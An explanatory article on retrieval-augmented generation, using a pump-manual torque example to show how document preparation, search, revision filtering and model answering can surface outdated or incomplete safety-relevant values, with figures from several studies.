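# Retrieval-augmented generation and the safety of documents used at inference time

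## What retrieval-augmented generation is and which data it uses

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model and a store of documents. Software searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model writes the answer. A hospital might use RAG with its treatment guidelines, or a manufacturer with its service manuals. Whoever maintains the documents can change the answers without altering the model, and outdated documents can also affect the answers.

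A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. Developers set the weights by training the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a first stage, pre-training, in which developers run enormous amounts of text through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, post-training, they refine the model for particular uses. Inference happens whenever somebody uses the trained model. The computer uses the weights to compute an answer from the user's text, but doesn't change them. *CloakLM* (2026), which deals with the theft of weights from servers, describes the same stored weights serving millions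 of requests without change.

A model's weights contain nothing from after its training, and nothing from documents its developers never had. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news. Fine-tuning the model on the missing text is one remedy, but it requires access to the weights, which vendors of closed models do not give. Its cost grows with the amount of text, and it can damage abilities the model already had. A model that answers from its weights also cannot identify the passage that supports a correct answer. Retrieval helps with all of these problems. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) counts RAG among the most successful professional uses of language models and gives two reasons for using it: the model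 can use an organisation's internal documents, and the reader can see which documents an answer is based on.

Many current models accept very long inputs, so an operator can sometimes skip the search and give the model the whole manual instead. According to *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), this generally improves accuracy but costs substantially more, and some systems now choose between the two methods based on the difficulty of the question. The long input may well be better for a single manual, but search is still the usual choice for a collection of thousands.

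### One question, from manual to answer

In an invented example, a company runs a maintenance assistant for a pump, and the assistant's document collection holds two revisions of the pump's manual. Revision C gives a tightening torque of 45 N·m (newton-metres) for one bolt. The manufacturer later changed the bolt and issued revision D, which gives 38 N·m. A technician asks the assistant for the torque. For a pump with the new bolt, the right answer is 38 N·m, and 45 N·m would be about 18 percent too much.

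In the form of RAG that Weber describes as common today, software prepares the manuals before the technician asks a question. It extracts their text and splits it into passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists, and a database stores the lists. When the question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers too. The retriever, the component that does the searching, returns the k passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. If k is 3, the search might return the torque passage from revision C, the one from revision D and a paragraph about lubricating the thread. Software pastes these into the prompt, the text the language model receives, and the language model generates an answer. The language model plays no part in the search and, as Weber notes, only has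 to formulate an answer from the material it is given.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write this last step as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

r = G(i, D_k, q)

G is the language model, r is its response, q is the question, and D_k is the set of k retrieved passages. The instruction is i, for which An and colleagues give the example "Answer the following question. You should only use the following documents." A template joins the three inputs into one text. Without retrieval, the formula would be r = G(i′, q), where i′ is a different instruction, and the model's weights would be the only source of facts beyond the question. The wording of i matters because operators want different things from the model. An and colleagues tested one instruction that restricts the model to the documents and another that also invites it to use its own knowledge, and they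 describe these as the two most popular strategies in practice.

The formula also makes retrieval failures easy to locate. If the search returns the passage from revision C but not the one from revision D, D_k contains only the old value. An answer of 45 N·m would then match its source but be wrong for the new bolt.

Many newer systems search more than once. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes standard RAG, which retrieves once and then generates, from agentic RAG, in which the model's output determines whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. An agentic version of the pump assistant might find both torque values, search again to find out why the value changed, and then answer. The final step still has the form above, but D_k is gathered over several rounds.

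### The 2020 system and what has changed since

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the term. They took a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut it into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed an embedding for each. Their generator was BART, a language model with 400 million weights, which is tiny by present standards. BART never received all the retrieved passages together. It worked out how probable an answer was given each passage separately, and the system then added up the results, counting a passage for more if the retriever had rated it higher:

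p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p_η(z | x) · Π_i p_θ(y_i | x, z, y_1 … y_(i−1))

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, and z ranges over the k best passages. The factor p_η(z | x) is the probability that the retriever assigns to passage z, and it rises with the similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question. The product after it is the generator's probability for the whole answer given that one passage, computed one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The subscript i counts tokens and is unrelated to the instruction i above. η and θ are the weights of the retriever and the generator.

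The sum can be illustrated with made-up numbers for the pump. Suppose the retriever gives revision C's passage a probability of 0.6 and revision D's 0.4, and the generator gives "45 N·m" a probability of 0.9 with revision C's passage and 0.1 with revision D's. The total for 45 is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the generator's probabilities for "38 N·m" are 0.05 and 0.85, its total is 0.03 + 0.34 = 0.37. The old value gets the higher total, mainly because the retriever rated the old passage higher. Lewis and colleagues also built a second version that computes the sum separately for each token, so that one answer can combine content from several passages.

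They trained the retriever and generator together on pairs of questions and answers, without telling the system which passage was the right one. Training adjusted the generator and the part of the retriever that embeds questions, but not the passage embeddings, since changing those would have meant repeatedly rebuilding the index, the searchable store of embeddings. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system's answer exactly matched the reference answer 44.5 percent of the time. T5-11B, a far larger model with 11 billion weights and no access to documents, scored 34.5 percent.

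In the experiment that matters most for the safety of documents, Lewis and colleagues asked the system who held each of 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. Between runs they changed only the index, which they built from either a 2016 or a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

| Index | Correct on the 2016 office-holders | Correct on the 2018 office-holders |
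|---|---|---|
| 2016 Wikipedia | 70% | 4% |
| 2018 Wikipedia | 12% | 68% |

Replacing the documents updated the answers without retraining. With an old index, the system gave the current office-holder only 4 percent of the time, and the pump assistant would have the same problem if nobody had loaded revision D. Even with the matching index, roughly three answers in ten were wrong, so having the right documents is not enough. The test used one question template and a small model that had learned to rely on retrieved passages, so the exact figures will not carry over to current systems.

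According to Tang and colleagues, current systems by default put the question and all the passages into a single prompt. This needs no change to the model, so an operator can use any model that accepts a long enough prompt, including one available only through a vendor's interface. Most systems no longer use joint training, although it helped somewhat. When Lewis and colleagues froze the retriever during training, the score of the version with one sum per answer fell from 44.0 to 41.2 percent on their development questions. Current systems also no longer sum over passages. A model that receives revisions C and D together can in principle work out that one replaces the other, which BART could not do with one passage at a time. However, no explicit number now fixes how much each passage counts towards the answer.

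### Four kinds of data

Four kinds of data can influence a RAG system's answers. They enter the system at different times, and only one of them affects the model's weights.

| Kind of data | When it enters | Changes the weights? | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Before anyone uses the model | Yes | General text about pumps, bolts and everything else |
| Static inference-time data | Prepared before the question, then read during the answer | No | Revisions C and D of the manual |
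| Live data | Fetched or measured during the answer | No | A pressure reading, or a web search for a notice from the bolt's maker |
| The user's question | With the request | No | "What torque for this bolt?" |

In the formula r = G(i, D_k, q), training data influence the response r through the weights of G, and q is the question. The passages in D_k come from static data. If a system uses live data, these are added to the prompt alongside the passages. The instruction i is a system setting, like the number k, and is not one of the four kinds of data.

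Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction for regulatory purposes in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They define a model as its trained weights and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, such as a RAG database. Loading revision D would therefore change the system but not the model. Some experimental designs blur this distinction. Tang and colleagues describe one that trains a separate set of weight changes for each document and merges the retrieved document's set into the model during inference. Such designs are rare, and in the default form of RAG the documents stay outside the weights.

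"Static" means that the document collection doesn't change while the system produces one answer, though it often changes between answers. If the company reloads its manuals every night, a question on Tuesday morning runs against Tuesday's snapshot, meaning one identified version of the collection and its index. The assistant doesn't alter that snapshot while answering, so an engineer who has kept a copy can repeat the search later over exactly the same text. The same question may get a different answer on Wednesday, but that answer also comes from one identifiable snapshot. An agentic system can accidentally break this condition if it searches several times over a few minutes and the nightly update happens between searches. Using the same snapshot until the answer is complete prevents this.

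Live data cannot be copied in advance. The pump pressure needed to answer tomorrow's question cannot be measured until tomorrow, and web search results depend on when the search is run. An operator can record what the system retrieved and limit what it will accept, but nobody can review the content before the question arrives.

A memory that the system writes for itself is a harder case because it looks so much like a document collection. Agents with long-term memory store past experiences as embeddings and retrieve the relevant ones at inference, which Mishra and colleagues describe as working like RAG but over the agent's own history. The search is the same, but the system can also add, merge and discard entries as it works, so answering one question can change what the next search finds. For example, the assistant might give a technician the old value and store a note that the bolt takes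 45 N·m. If someone removes revision C from the collection a month later, the note remains without a manual to support it, and the next search may return it as if it were a source. If an operator stopped the writing, reviewed the entries and loaded them as a read-only collection, the entries would then count as static data.

### Parameter specification in its two senses

"Parameter specification" has no settled meaning in work on RAG. Machine-learning papers use "parameters" for a model's weights, which is why Lewis and colleagues call the knowledge in BART "parametric memory". Engineers use the same word for the values that a machine must conform to. Calling the numbers inside the model "weights" removes one source of confusion, but "parameter specification" still has two senses that matter for a RAG system.

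As a working definition, a parameter specification is the controlled record of two kinds of values. The first kind is the system's own settings: the length of the passages, the number of passages retrieved (k), the instruction text and the model version. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies such settings by changing the configuration of an otherwise fixed pipeline and observing how its behaviour changes. The second kind is safety-relevant values inside the documents, such as a drug dose or the torque for a bolt. "Controlled" is meant in the usual engineering sense, that someone with the authority to do so approves each change and the earlier values stay on file.

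For the pump assistant, the record might include the k value of 3, the model version and the approved instruction. It would also include the new bolt's torque of 38 N·m from revision D, which replaced the 45 N·m in revision C. The settings and the document values belong in the same record because a change in either can cause the assistant to show the technician the wrong number. If someone lowers k from 3 to 1 to save money and the passage from revision C ranks first, the assistant no longer retrieves the correct torque, even though revision D is still correct.

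## How the document collection is prepared and searched

Each step in preparing and searching a document collection can lose information, and later steps rarely recover it. If text extraction drops a column from a pump manual's torque table, a better search will not find the missing numbers.

### Collecting files and extracting their text

Preparing the collection begins with copying files from folders, websites or databases. A file may be missed, for example because revision D exists only on one engineer's laptop. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes how an outside source can also change its content or format without notice. The change then enters the collection unnoticed unless the software records the state of the source when it makes the copy. Material can also move to a new location. *Still Fresh?* (2026) gives the example of LangChain,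 a software library whose code for AI agents moved to a different repository in 2025. A collector that kept copying only the old repository would have missed the moved code, although the 2025 snapshot could still generally support the older questions.

Copying too much also causes problems. *ContextNest* (2026) warns that a system that indexes a whole storage area, including version history, may return superseded documents alongside current ones. A subfolder named "archive" would be enough to cause this at the pump company.

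Extraction then converts files to plain text. A PDF usually records where each character sits on the page, not which row and column of a table it belongs to, so the software has to infer the structure. Suppose revision D's table lists 38 N·m for dry threads and 30 N·m for lubricated threads in separate columns. The extracted line may read "M12 38 30", with the column headings several lines away or missing. On scanned pages, character recognition can lose a decimal point and turn 4.5 into 45. A warning that exists only as a picture is lost unless the software also processes images. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) converts PDFs to Markdown, a text format that marks headings and tables, which keeps some of the structure for the next step.

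### Splitting the text into passages

Splitting divides a document's text into passages. Short passages match a specific question more precisely, but they include less of the surrounding text. Long passages keep the context, but one embedding then has to represent several subjects, and fewer passages fit in the prompt.

Ford, Rane and Leavy (2026), in *Navigating Global AI Regulation*, split 242 regulatory documents into 38,750 passages using two methods. If a law had numbered articles or sections, each became one passage, and the software split it further only if it exceeded 2,000 characters. Continuous prose, such as a national strategy, became passages of 1,000 characters, each sharing 200 characters with its neighbour so that a sentence near a boundary would appear whole in at least one of them.

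Even so, when one test question asked what Article 17 of the European data protection regulation says, the search returned sentence fragments of the article. The answer correctly named the right to erasure and gave three conditions for it, but an automatic check found support in the fragments for only half of the answer's claims. The model may have filled the gaps from its training, which works for a famous law but would not work for an obscure pump.

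Splitting a maintenance manual into passages is dangerous when it separates a value from its conditions. Suppose revision D has the heading "Pumps with the new bolt only" above its torque table. If the heading and table fall in different passages, the table's passage gives 38 N·m without showing that it applies only to some pumps. Or suppose the instruction to close both valves and release the pressure comes two paragraphs before the table. A question about torque resembles the table much more than the instruction, so the retriever may return only the table, and the technician would get the right number without the step that prevents an injury.

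Common ways to keep a warning with the text it applies to include splitting documents only at headings, copying the document title and section heading into every passage, and searching over small passages but giving the model the whole section around each match. Overlapping passages help only when the warning is close to a boundary. None of these methods detects warnings, so someone still has to check the passages that contain critical values.

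### Labels, embeddings and the index

Next, software attaches labels, called metadata, that describe each passage. Ford and colleagues record the jurisdiction, title, year, language, document type and legal status, such as draft or enacted. For the pump manual, the most important label is the revision. Software can often read it from the file name or a header, and a language model can extract it when neither shows it. Stuhlmann and colleagues indexed the same software documentation with each method, and the resulting systems answered 87.6 and 86.9 percent of questions correctly, a difference too small to matter. But these documents had unusually regular version markers, and a scanned manual with a handwritten "Rev. D" on the cover would be harder.

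Software then computes an embedding for each passage, which in Ford and colleagues' system is a list of 768 numbers. It captures the passage's subject well but its details poorly. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose old and new versions are almost equally similar to a question about it, even though a period has changed from 30 to 60 days. The same would happen if a torque changed from 45 to 38 N·m in an otherwise identical sentence.

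The embeddings then go into the index. An exact index compares the question with every passage, and Ford and colleagues used one for their fairly small collection. Larger collections often use approximate indexes, which are faster because they skip most of the comparisons but can miss a passage that an exact search would have found. An index works only with the embedding model that produced its embeddings. Cesarano and Monperrus count this among the dependencies that no software tool currently tracks or enforces. If an engineer upgrades the embedding model for questions but doesn't rebuild the index, the similarity scores become meaningless, and the system may still return k passages without an error message.

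### Ranking by words and by meaning

Ranking takes in the question and the index and produces an ordered list of passages. The standard formula for matching words is BM25:

BM25(q, d) = Σ_t IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / (f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n_t + 0.5) / (n_t + 0.5))

The sum runs over the words t of the question q. For a passage d, f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, |d| is the length of d in words, and L is the average length of all passages. N is the number of passages in the collection, and n_t is the number that contain t. The constants k₁ and b are often about 1.2 and 0.75. Despite its name, k₁ is unrelated to the number of passages retrieved.

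IDF gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 1,000 passages, a word like "torque" that occurs in 20 of them has a weight of 3.89, while "the", which occurs in 990, has a weight of 0.01. The fraction after it limits the effect of repetition. In a passage of average length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 1, two multiply it by 1.375, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2. Longer passages score lower for the same number of occurrences.

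BM25 is useful for part numbers and error codes, where the exact string matters. It doesn't match "tightening moment" in a passage to "torque" in the technician's question. It also can't separate two revisions that differ only in a value, such as 45 in one and 38 in the other, because the question contains neither number.

Embedding search handles synonyms better. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows:

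cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of the two arrows' lengths. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Many systems combine this score with BM25 in a hybrid search.

Some systems then rerank the results. Embedding search compares lists of numbers computed separately for the question and the passage. A reranking model instead processes the question and one passage together, which allows a closer comparison but takes too long for a whole collection. The system therefore reranks only a few dozen candidates and keeps the best k. Reranking can move a good passage from 20th place to first, but only if the initial search found it.

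Simple rules can do the same job as a reranking model. Ford and colleagues found that embedding search often ranked reports about a law above the law itself, so they adjusted the scores to favour enacted legislation over policy papers. A maintenance system could favour the manufacturer's manual over a technician's notes in the same way.

### Choosing the right revision

Three numbers per embedding are enough to show how the pump assistant can go wrong. Let the question be (0.6, 0.8, 0), the torque passage from revision C (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the one from revision D (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). All three arrows have length 1, so the cosine is just the sum of the products:

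cos(q, C) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96

cos(q, D) = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.64 + 0 × 0.48 = 0.872

Revision D might score lower because its passage also explains the bolt change, which moves its embedding away from a plain question about torque. With k = 1, the retriever returns only revision C, with its superseded value of 45 N·m. With k = 2, it returns both passages, provided no other passage scores above 0.872, and the model then receives two conflicting values.

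Filtering before ranking avoids the conflict. The software first removes every passage whose label is not "revision D" and then ranks the rest, so the passage with 38 N·m comes first even though its score is still 0.872. If the system instead ranks first with k = 1 and then filters, it retrieves only the revision C passage, discards it and returns nothing. Systems that filter after the search, like Ford and colleagues', therefore fetch several times as many candidates as they need.

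The filter is only as good as the labels:

| Labels in the index | Torque passages that pass the filter "revision D" | Value retrieved at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | D | 38 N·m |
| C's passage wrongly carries the label D | C and D | 45 N·m |
| The two labels are swapped | C | 45 N·m |
| D's passage has no label | None | No torque value |

In the two cases that return 45 N·m, the assistant would probably cite revision D as its source. This makes the error harder to notice than if the system had no filter, because a technician who checks the revision on the screen will see the expected letter.

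*StaleBench* (2026) measured an error of this kind in a memory system for AI agents. One release of the system could mark a stored item as updated without rewriting its text. For 84 of 150 queries, the search returned an item marked as updated whose text still contained the old value. Scoring by identifier rated these results as clean, and differed from scoring by text by 34 percentage points on whether the top result was current. Tests of a revision filter should therefore compare the retrieved value with the manual as well as check the label.

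Deleting revision C would be simpler than filtering, but the older pumps still have the old bolt and need 45 N·m. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, studied the same problem in French tax law, where the rate that applies depends on the year in question. They wrote 209 questions whose answers depend on a version of the law other than the one now in force. With an index of current law only, the search never found the right version, and the eleven tested models answered an average of 2.7 percent of the questions correctly. The average was low partly because they had selected questions that the current text doesn't answer. Searching all versions and taking the date in the question into account raised the average to 98.3 percent, which is a more informative result. The pump assistant would similarly have to identify which bolt a pump has, perhaps from the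 pump's serial number, before choosing a revision.

Favouring recent documents is a weaker substitute for a filter. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested a reranking rule that scores a document as

s = 0.5 · cos(q, d) + 0.5 · r + 0.1 · I

r is the document's year, rescaled from 0 for the oldest document to 1 for the newest, and I is 1 if the text explicitly mentions replacing earlier guidance and 0 otherwise. For the pump, if I is 0 for both passages, revision C would score 0.48 and revision D 0.936, so the right passage would rank higher. If someone had swapped the dates, revision C would score 0.98 and revision D only 0.436.

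Ahmed and colleagues observed the same reversal in a test using 317 facts that had changed in medicine, law, software and platform policy. The index held one current and two outdated documents for each fact. With correct dates, the rule reduced the rate at which outdated text turned a right answer into a wrong one by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. When the dates were incorrect, it never selected the current document in any of the four fields and did worse than plain similarity search.

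Even correct dates may not show which version is newer. Stuhlmann and colleagues note that Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and that the documentation for the older version 3.6.15 is more recent than that for 3.8.10. A manufacturer that reissues revision C to fix a spelling mistake would cause the same problem.

### How often the search misses or returns outdated text

The usual measure of missed passages is recall at k:

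recall at k = (relevant passages among the top k) / (all relevant passages)

Testers average recall over many questions. If the pump question needs both the torque passage from revision D and the pressure warning, and the top three results contain only the torque passage, recall at 3 is 0.5. Some studies instead report a hit rate, which counts a question as a success if at least one relevant passage appears, so the same search would count as a success.

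Neither measure penalises outdated passages, so *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) counted these separately. The study used BM25 to search 219,463 current and historical versions of Wikipedia articles, with 10,000 test questions about facts that had changed. A current document appeared in the top five results for 87.1 percent of the questions and an outdated one for 88.4 percent, so the search did not favour current documents.

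Ouyang and colleagues then lowered the scores of older documents. Outdated documents now appeared for 49.5 percent of the questions, but current ones fell to 70.2 percent, perhaps because a page can be correct without having been edited recently. Reranking didn't solve the problem either. With one embedding model, it raised the hit rate for current passages from 73.1 to 77.5 percent, but it also raised the rate for outdated ones from 55.1 to 56.8 percent. The outdated documents were earlier versions of the same articles, which are unusually hard to tell apart. Most manuals and procedures also have earlier versions, so the result is relevant to them.

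Filtering by version works much better than plain embedding search. Stuhlmann and colleagues wrote 869 questions about 882 versions of software documents. For one question about version 2.0 of the PyTorch library, plain embedding search ranked the page for 2.0 last of seven, behind pages for later versions that describe a feature 2.0 does not have. With the language model gpt-5.4-mini, plain RAG answered 40.5 percent of the questions correctly. A system that first identified the document and version from the question, then searched only there, answered 85.5 percent correctly. Their full system, which also stored descriptions of the changes between versions, reached 94.4 percent. A simple filter on labels accounted for most of the improvement over plain RAG. Some of the improvement came from a catalogue the system could use to look up which versions exist, which about one in six questions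 asked. The test also used roughly equal numbers of six question types, a mix that real users would not produce.

A filter of this kind works only when the new information arrives as a new version of the old document, and often it doesn't. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of a security engineer who asks whether a flaw in lodash, a software library, still has no fix. The original report closely matches the question, but the release note announcing the fix uses different words and ranked 420th in a collection of 2,300 documents. The pump company would have the same problem if the manufacturer had announced the new torque in a bulletin about "fastener replacement" and left the manual at revision C.

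Bacellar tested this on three collections and counted a search as successful only if it gave the right answer and the top five results contained no superseded document without one that replaces it. Embedding search succeeded on 27.0 percent of questions about security flaws, 17.2 percent about overruled US Supreme Court decisions and 6.4 percent about drug records. A two-stage method, which finds similar documents and then looks for later ones that replace them about the same product, case or drug, raised these figures to 97.5, 92.6 and 77.4 percent. This method needs rules that define when one document replaces another, and it must recognise when two documents concern the same thing. In a further test, GPT-4o-mini wrongly stated that a flaw had no fix on 39 percent of questions with embedding search alone and 16 percent with the two-stage method.

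### RAGuard: reserving places for safety text

A search can easily miss safety instructions for a similar reason. A question about replacing a part resembles the repair manual, while the rule about working at height may be in a regulation that never mentions the part. *RAGuard* (Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for offshore wind turbine maintenance. It keeps one index for technical documents and another for safety documents, sends each question to both, and reserves a fixed number of places in the prompt for passages from each. An extension, SafetyClamp, fetches a larger pool of candidates, fills the reserved places and gives any remaining places to the next best passages from either index.

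The test used 100 maintenance questions. For each one, Walker and colleagues marked the correct technical text and the relevant clauses of two British regulations, on work equipment and on work at height. They tried 1,330 combinations of settings and selected the ones with the best average of technical and safety recall. Embedding search gave the best results:

| Method | Places in the prompt | Technical recall | Safety recall |
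|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 10, not divided | 0.925 | 0.09 |
| RAGuard | 3 technical, 7 safety | 0.535 | 0.92 |
| RAGuard with SafetyClamp | 5 technical, 5 safety | 0.790 | 0.95 |

Standard RAG almost always found the repair instructions but almost never found the safety rules. Reserving places for the safety rules meant they were found far more often, but less of the technical text was retrieved. BM25 was poor at finding both kinds of text, with a technical recall of at most 0.25.

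The exact figures should be treated with caution because the paper also gives lower ones. Elsewhere, it reports the safety recall of the two RAGuard methods as 0.5175 and 0.4375, and the abstract claims only "more than 50%". The higher figures may count a question as a success if any required clause appears, while the lower ones average the share of clauses found. That cannot fully explain the difference, since the technical recall of plain RAGuard also changes, from 0.535 to 0.665. The table also seems inconsistent with the paper's formulas. With five places reserved for each kind and ten in total, SafetyClamp has no remaining places to fill, so it should return the same passages as plain RAGuard with a five-five split. Yet the best score for plain RAGuard is much lower. Walker and colleagues also chose the settings on the same 100 questions they used for the results, which tends to make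 results look better than they would on new questions.

The strictest measure, and the most relevant for a technician, is how often the prompt contained every required clause. Walker and colleagues found that the best method achieved this for 7 percent of the questions. They did not test whether the model's answers became safer. Reserving places for safety text ensures that some of it reaches the model, but similarity still determines which text the model receives. For procedures with known hazards, a fixed link from each procedure to its warnings would avoid this dependence on similarity, although somebody would have to create and maintain the links.

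### When the model issues its own searches

In agentic RAG, the language model can start further searches. Walker and colleagues describe two designs for deciding when to do so. FLARE searches again when the model's certainty about the text it is generating falls below a threshold. Self-RAG trains the model to produce special markers that assess its draft and request more passages.

Searching in several rounds can find more of the relevant text than searching once. Ford and colleagues cite work on legal contracts by Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which several rounds achieved a recall of 78.67 percent, against 74.67 percent for one round. The gain was modest, and several rounds still missed more than a fifth of the relevant text.

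Extra rounds of searching don't necessarily help with outdated documents. Stuhlmann and colleagues point out that an agent that searches more of a collection still encounters conflicting versions. A superseded manual also gives its value as plainly as a current one, so a trigger based on uncertainty might never start another search. If the pump assistant's first search returns only revision C, nothing in that passage indicates that the 45 N·m value should be checked.

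Repeated search also makes it harder to predict what text will reach the model. With one exact search over a fixed snapshot, an engineer can run thousands of likely questions through the retriever, without the language model, and list every passage it returns. When the model writes the later queries, a small difference in the wording of its first draft can lead to a different second query and different documents. The engineer then has to run the whole system, preferably several times per question, and still sees only a sample of the passages it could retrieve.

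If the search software applies the revision filter to every query, no query can return a passage labeled "revision C", however the model words it. An instruction in the prompt to search only revision D does not guarantee this. Logging each query and its results also lets an investigator see afterwards which passages the model received.

### Placing whole documents in the prompt

Putting the complete pump manual in the prompt avoids splitting it into passages, which can separate a table from its heading or a warning from its procedure, and ranking those passages, which can leave the warning out. Errors from text extraction remain. If extraction dropped the table's column headings, the model receives the manual without them.

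Supplying a whole document makes the input very predictable when the operator always uses the same one. A reviewer can read the exact text the model will receive for every question. With a larger collection, the system still has to choose a document, and choosing the wrong one does more harm than ranking a passage badly, because the whole prompt may then come from revision C. Supplying both revisions brings back the conflict between 45 and 38 N·m, but it helps with questions about what changed between them. Stuhlmann and colleagues explain that such a change may not appear in the text of either version, so the model has to infer it by comparing the two.

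A long manual can undo the advantage. If it exceeds the model's limit, some software cuts off the end without warning, and the missing pages may include the torque tables. Even when the whole manual fits, a predictable input doesn't make the answer predictable, because the model may draw on any of several hundred pages.

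## How the model uses the passages it is given

A language model answers from the passages in the prompt and from what its weights retain from training, often called its memory. Every word it generates depends on both the prompt and the weights, so an instruction to use only the documents makes answers from memory less likely but doesn't rule them out.

An and colleagues measured how often models fail to follow an instruction to use only the supplied documents. They gave eleven models this instruction, 445 factual questions, and five randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraphs. A model that obeyed would answer almost nothing correctly. Phi-3-Medium still got 28.8 percent right and Llama-2-70B 21.1 percent, while GPT-4o got 2.9 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.9 percent. The test counted only correct answers, so it missed any wrong answers that also came from memory.

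### When the passages contain the answer

Retrieval helps most when the passages contain the answer. A safe system should then give that answer, along with any conditions the passages attach. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested five small open models on 1,000 harmless questions. The models answered 3.6 to 9.6 percent correctly without documents and 82.4 to 91.9 percent correctly with documents that included the answer. The low scores without documents suggest that the models had memorized few of these facts and that the gain would be smaller for common knowledge.

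Most of the gain disappeared in a second test, which added distracting passages and limited the amount of text containing the answer. Scores fell to between 20.4 and 33.3 percent. The test made both changes at once, so it can't separate their effects. Real searches also return a mixture of useful and useless passages, so an operator shouldn't expect the improvement measured with ideal passages.

Retrieval can make a system worse. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI system for research groups, compared three models with and without a fixed set of five retrieved documents. The documents lowered all three models' scores, by between 0.176 and 0.306. When the search missed the relevant document, the two Qwen models treated the information as unavailable instead of trying to answer from memory. The third model, gpt-oss-20b, stopped without giving a final answer on 162 of 199 questions, which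 looks more like a technical fault. Not answering from memory is a drawback in a literature assistant, but it may be what the operator wants in a system that gives drug doses.

How often a system declines to answer can matter more than how accurate its answers are. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), three commercial RAG services were almost equally accurate when they answered, at 97.0 to 98.0 percent, but Google's Gemini service declined 0.2 percent of the questions, OpenAI's 3.3 percent and CustomGPT.ai's 11.1 percent.

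### When the passages are related but insufficient

A safe system should indicate when the passages don't contain the full answer, and still provide any part they support. To test this, researchers need a way to decide whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the context, meaning the passages supplied with a question, as sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in them. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born. For the question of which country Ali lives in, the context is insufficient if it includes only the fact that Ali lives in Paris, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

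A document can count as sufficient context even if the answer it supports is wrong. For example, a document that gives the wrong birthplace for someone is still sufficient context for a question about where they were born. Software can therefore check sufficiency while a system is running, without knowing the right answer, but the check won't catch an outdated or mistaken document.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 question-context pairs by hand, without looking at the reference answers. They judged 63 contexts sufficient and 52 insufficient. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition of sufficient context and one worked example, and its labels agreed with theirs 93 percent of the time. That was accurate enough to label three larger question sets automatically. In one of these, whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4 percent of the contexts were insufficient.

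On the 115 hand-labelled pairs, five models responded as follows (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
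| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

When the context was insufficient, the models gave a wrong answer between 15 and 40 percent of the time instead of declining to answer. Each question with insufficient context counts for about two percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Even with sufficient context, the best model in the table got 3.2 percent of the questions wrong.

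A system that declines whenever the context is insufficient discards many right answers. On the larger question sets, leading models were correct 35 to 62 percent of the time despite insufficient context, mostly because they had the answer in memory and sometimes because they guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its chance of being right, and had the system decline when the combined score fell below a threshold. Among the questions the system answered, the share it got right rose by 2 to 10 percent. An operator can set the threshold higher where a wrong answer could injure someone.

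Training a model to decline questions worked less well. Joren and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on examples in which they had changed a fifth of the answers to "I don't know". On the question set that requires combining facts, the trained versions declined 1.2 and 2.2 percent of questions, down from 11.8 percent before training.

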